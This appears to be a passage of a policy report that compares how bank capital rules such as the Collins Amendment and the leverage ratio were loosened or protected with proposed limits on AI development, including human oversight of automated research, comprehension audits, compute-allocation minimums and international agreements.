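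A bank that runs short of capital can usually rebuild it, as the largest groups did before the eSLR took effect. A developer can stop using a model, but it can't make its staff forget the methods behind it or take back stolen weights. A limit that is too loose may therefore do more lasting harm in AI than in banking. A government can later lift a limit that is too strict, but the benefits will have been delayed and a rival may have moved ahead.

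Only a few companies develop the most advanced models, so auditors could cover most of the field from inside a handful of offices, and an agreement would need few signatures. But Mancur Olson's point that small groups organize more easily also applies to these companies, which could help them lobby to loosen the limits.

Bank supervisors had legal powers before 2008 but often did not use them, which makes banking's advantage over AI regulation less clear. AI regulators mostly lack such powers, so even a determined official could not order a developer to slow its research.

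Rivalry between countries makes AI limits harder to maintain. US banks complained about foreign rivals with lower requirements, but those rivals still had to meet a minimum that the Basel Committee had written. AI research has no equivalent minimum. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that favors slowing AI development, puts the American lead over China at four to eight months. It estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if US developers stopped, because Chinese developers rely partly on American models and algorithms. If these rough figures are right, a limit in the United States alone could last for months, but not many years, before China caught up.

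A leverage limit restricts a bank's assets relative to its equity, so the bank can keep growing if its owners add equity. The developers' thresholds instead refer to a model's ability or the speed of progress. The "oversight gap" that Chan and colleagues describe, which is the difference between the oversight that research needs and the oversight it gets, is closer to leverage. Suppose a team can properly check 200 experiments a week. If its agents run 250, people check 80 percent of them. If the agents run 2,000, people check 10 percent. A rule that people must check at least 50 percent would let the team choose between more reviewers, better tools and fewer experiments, much as a bank chooses between more equity and fewer assets. The difficult part of such a rule would be defining a proper check.

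### A floor in statute: the Collins Amendment

Section 171 of the Dodd-Frank Act is the most direct attempt in US law to stop regulators from loosening capital rules. It is named after Susan Collins, a Republican senator from Maine. FDIC staff first drafted it, reflecting the views of the agency's chairman, Sheila Bair, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance (2010). The Senate adopted it by unanimous consent. Collins objected that regulators could let large institutions meet weaker standards than small banks, which she said "makes no sense whatsoever".

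The text in the U.S. Code sets two floors, for both risk-based and leverage requirements:

- A large bank's minimum requirement may not be less than the "generally applicable" one, which regulators set for insured banks of any size.
- It may not be "quantitatively lower" than the generally applicable requirement in force on July 21, 2010.

Regulators put the first floor into practice by making large banks calculate their risk-based capital twice, once with standard risk weights and once with the more complex method that uses their own models. The stricter result applies. Suppose a bank's risk-weighted assets are 900 by the standard weights and 750 by its own models. At 10 percent, it needs 90 of capital, not 75, so a generous model can't save it anything. (The two calculations use different buffers, which this example ignores.)

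The floor stayed in place during the pandemic. In 2020 the Federal Reserve excluded Treasuries and reserves from the SLR, but the Federal Register (2020) notice stated that the older leverage ratio, which section 171 protects, was unchanged. The agency then asked Congress for more room. Randal Quarles, the Federal Reserve's head of supervision, wrote in a letter that section 171 complicated its response to severe stress, according to American Banker's *Agencies signal support for more capital relief in midst of crisis*. A letter from the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2020) criticized this lobbying. Senate Republicans added a provision to a pandemic relief bill that would have let regulators override the floor, and Collins filed an amendment to remove it, according to Americans for Financial Reform's *Senate Pandemic Relief Bill Would Weaken Key Safeguard Against Financial Crisis*. Congress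 did not enact the provision.

It also limited the 2025 cut. When the agencies proposed the lower eSLR, they noted that the older leverage ratio would still require more capital than the risk-based rules at about half of the largest groups' bank subsidiaries, and that changing the older ratio would raise questions under section 171. A bank trade group argued that the law allowed the agencies to cut that ratio from 4 percent to 3 percent, since the best-rated banks had faced only 3 percent in 2010.

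The 2026 proposals are a harder test. The agencies would drop the double calculation and have the largest banks use only a new "expanded" method, which any other bank could choose to adopt. *Bank Regulatory Capital* (2026), by the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell, suggests that this option appears designed to satisfy the amendment. If every bank may use the expanded method, it is also "generally applicable", and the largest banks meet the floor by using it.

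Kress (2026), a banking law scholar who wrote to the agencies with several co-signers, called this reading "too clever by half". The agencies do not expect many small banks to choose the expanded method. They estimate that the largest groups would have $7.768 trillion of risk-weighted assets under it, or $7.776 trillion if the standard calculation stayed as a floor. The agencies could remove this $8 billion difference, which is 0.1 percent of the total, with a small adjustment. Kress worries more about later years, when banks could rearrange their holdings to lower the new figure and no second calculation would limit the reduction.

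The proposals also do not discuss section 171, although the agencies had explained how earlier proposals complied with it. The agencies had not finished the rules by October 2026. If someone sues over the final version, a court will decide what "generally applicable" means without deferring to the agencies, as a 2024 Supreme Court decision requires. One weakness in the amendment's design is that Congress set the floor by referring to another rule, which the agencies write.

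AI seems to have no close equivalent of the amendment. The AI Futures Project has proposed legal minimums for how developers use their computing power, which auditors can count. A developer might have to use at least 70 percent of it to serve outside customers and at least 25 percent for safety research that it publishes, leaving at most 5 percent for making models more capable. The project expects companies to look for ways around this, such as having a customer use the model to generate training data and send the data back. The proposal would also let the government adjust the percentages, so Congress itself would have to write the minimums into law to create a floor like the one in banking.

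### Relief that ends unless someone renews it

If a looser rule has an end date, those who want to keep it must get it extended, and in 2021 the large banks failed to extend their relief from the leverage limit. But that is a single case, and regulators could have extended the relief if the Treasury market had still been in trouble.

No one seems to have proposed this design for exceptions to AI limits, though it would be easy to add to the clauses about rivals. A developer that lowered its safeguards to match a competitor would have to restore them after, say, six months unless its board voted in public to continue. The design would work less well for AI because the effects of an exception would outlast it. When the banks' relief expired, Treasuries and reserves went back into the calculation, but a developer that spent six months automating its research under an exception would keep the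 resulting models and methods after the safeguards returned.

### Measurement by people outside the firm

Banks have outside auditors and government examiners, but what these outsiders knew did not prevent the failures of 2008, as the SEC's supervision of Bear Stearns showed. Measurements by outsiders therefore need to trigger consequences.

Bodkin and colleagues propose "comprehension audits". An independent auditor picks a piece of research, such as a change to how a company trains its models, and questions the people responsible for it, who may not use AI during the meeting. At least one of them must thoroughly understand each part of its design and how it works. They must also know the findings well, but they don't have to explain the model's internals beyond what experts in the field know. If they fail, they must stop that work, and the company must hold back any release that depends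 on it, until they pass. A unit that fails repeatedly loses permission to release anything and must undo earlier releases. Bodkin and colleagues know of no published scheme that makes understanding a condition for continuing AI development.

Auditors would examine only a sample. If staff don't understand 10 percent of a company's research projects, a random sample of 20 has an 88 percent chance of including at least one of those projects, while a sample of five has a 41 percent chance. The audits don't require a unit for measuring automation, since they test people instead. But the grade depends on judgment, and employees who understand a system may still choose to build something dangerous.

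The AI Futures Project would go further and have several outside assessors, with the same access as employees, estimate the risk of catastrophe at each company. In its illustration, the government permits a risk of about 1 percent a month. If three companies each ran that risk, the combined chance of catastrophe would reach 40 percent in about 17 months. The project admits that this risk is enormously high compared with the limits for aircraft, but presents it as an improvement on the 75 percent it assumes for development at full speed. These figures are assumptions. The project also expects companies to press the assessors to call their models safe, and doubts that an institution could easily resist that pressure.

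Government testing also has weaknesses. In the framework that the Institute for Security and Technology examined, the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would have to evaluate each frontier model before release. But it could not block a release, and developers could go ahead without the evaluation if CAISI missed its deadline. If CAISI had too few staff to meet its deadlines, the effect would be the same as loosening the rule.

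### Published estimates of each change

US regulators normally estimate how a proposed change will affect banks' capital. For the 2026 proposals, Federal Reserve staff gave the board figures in a memo, according to the Oklahoma Bankers Association's *Regulators release proposals to ease bank capital requirements* (2026). Estimates like these have helped opponents make their case. Lisa Cook's objection to the 2025 cut relied on the agencies' own figure for the insured banks, and Kress's argument about the floor uses the agencies' figures for risk-weighted assets.

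Publishing an estimate doesn't oblige anyone to check it later. No one seems to have published a comparison of the SEC's 2004 estimate for haircuts with what happened. An estimate for one rule can also mislead if another rule is about to change, as Cook warned in 2025.

Chan and colleagues recommend that AI companies start tracking their metrics, and that governments set up confidential reporting, perhaps publishing only totals for the industry. Anthropic and OpenAI already publish some figures on how their staff use AI. Neither has proposed a level at which those figures would trigger a limit, according to Bodkin and colleagues. Developers could also state, each time they revise a framework, which of their current models would have crossed the old threshold and which would cross the new one. This would not require a common unit, but it would be more credible with an outside check, because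 developers would be reporting on themselves.

### International minimums

The Basel standard probably helped to limit the 2025 cut, but the Basel Committee cannot compel countries to follow it. Mondaq's *US banking agencies propose sweeping overhaul of capital framework* describes the 2026 US proposals as stricter than the standard in some respects and looser in others, and warns that other countries might relax their own rules in response. A minimum can also become the level that everyone settles on, even if it is too low.

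The closest AI proposal is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which would have the United States and China lead an agreement with verified caps on computing power and bans on dangerous research. A looser effort came in 2024, when the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings of scientists, issued a statement that no AI system should improve itself without "explicit human approval and assistance". Bodkin and colleagues argue that approval means nothing if the person giving it does not understand the work.

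An international agreement on AI limits would be harder to verify than one on bank capital, because a government could hide computing power from inspectors. The AI Futures Project also warns that chips left idle under an agreement would be available for a very fast advance if it collapsed. Even so, the project thinks an agreement could provide years of extra time, compared with at most about one year from American limits alone.

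### The case against limits that are hard to change

The strongest evidence against fixed limits comes from the Collins Amendment. Regulators meant the standard calculation to be a backstop to banks' other capital calculation. *Has the Collins Amendment reached its endgame?*, on Risk.net, reports that within five years the standard calculation had become the binding constraint for most large banks. *The Collins flaw*, on the same site, reports that in one quarter it bound all eight of the largest. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in 2025 that the double requirement did not come from "a principled calibration methodology". Banks had their own reasons to dislike the double requirement, but they lobbied to keep it when they expected a lighter buffer on the other calculation.

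Quarles gave the best practical example of the drawback of setting a limit in law. In 2020 frightened customers were moving cash into banks, and he told senators that without relief the banks would eventually have to turn customers away, according to SIFMA's *Senate Banking Committee Hearing with Financial Regulators*. He wanted to temporarily exclude those safe assets from the older leverage ratio, but the law did not allow it. He still thought the amendment was useful for keeping the ratio from weakening. In a faster crisis, waiting for Congress to change the law could do serious harm.

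The objection is stronger for AI, because developers set their first thresholds with very little evidence. Anthropic's 2024 threshold rested on an unproven judgment that danger would begin near the point where a model could replace a junior researcher. If Congress had frozen that version in law, Anthropic might have had to stop work in 2026 until it could defend its models against the best state hackers, which RAND thought no company could do alone. People who would welcome that result would need a better reason for it than an early guess.

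A law that froze each developer's own framework would also bind the most careful companies most tightly and lead others to promise little. The Collins Amendment avoids this because its floor is based on a rule for all banks. An AI version would need a common rule too.

Automation may also make research safer. Chan and colleagues note that AI agents leave detailed logs, that companies can monitor them continuously in ways that would be unacceptable for people, and that researchers freed from routine work could spend more time on oversight. A strict cap would give up some of these benefits. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* argues that it is still unclear how much automation will speed up AI or add to its risks, and warns that a backlash could produce badly reasoned rules. The Institute for Progress proposes a conditional limit instead. The government would define in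 advance a threshold at which automated research is likely to pose severe risks. If a company crossed it, the government would give the company incentives to move people and computing power to safety work or to spreading the benefits of existing models.

These objections apply most strongly to a numerical limit fixed in law, and less to outside measurement, published estimates and end dates for exceptions. These measures let regulators correct a mistaken limit while making it harder to loosen one quietly. They would be useful now, before anyone knows the right number.

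Those who have just loosened a rule can also benefit from making it hard to change. Wall Street banks hope that Democratic members of the Federal Reserve's board will support the 2026 capital proposals, because rules with votes from both parties are harder to reverse, according to Schroeder's *Pourquoi les banques de Wall Street souhaitent que les démocrates soutiennent leur plan d'allègement*, a Reuters article translated into French.

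Waiting for better evidence is also risky. The AI Futures Project wants strict limits to begin at about the point where companies would rather lose all their human software engineers than stop using AI. Its members expect that point to come between 2027 and 2030. The group acknowledges that a government that waits until then may change its mind, or may not agree that the point has come until models have passed more dangerous milestones.
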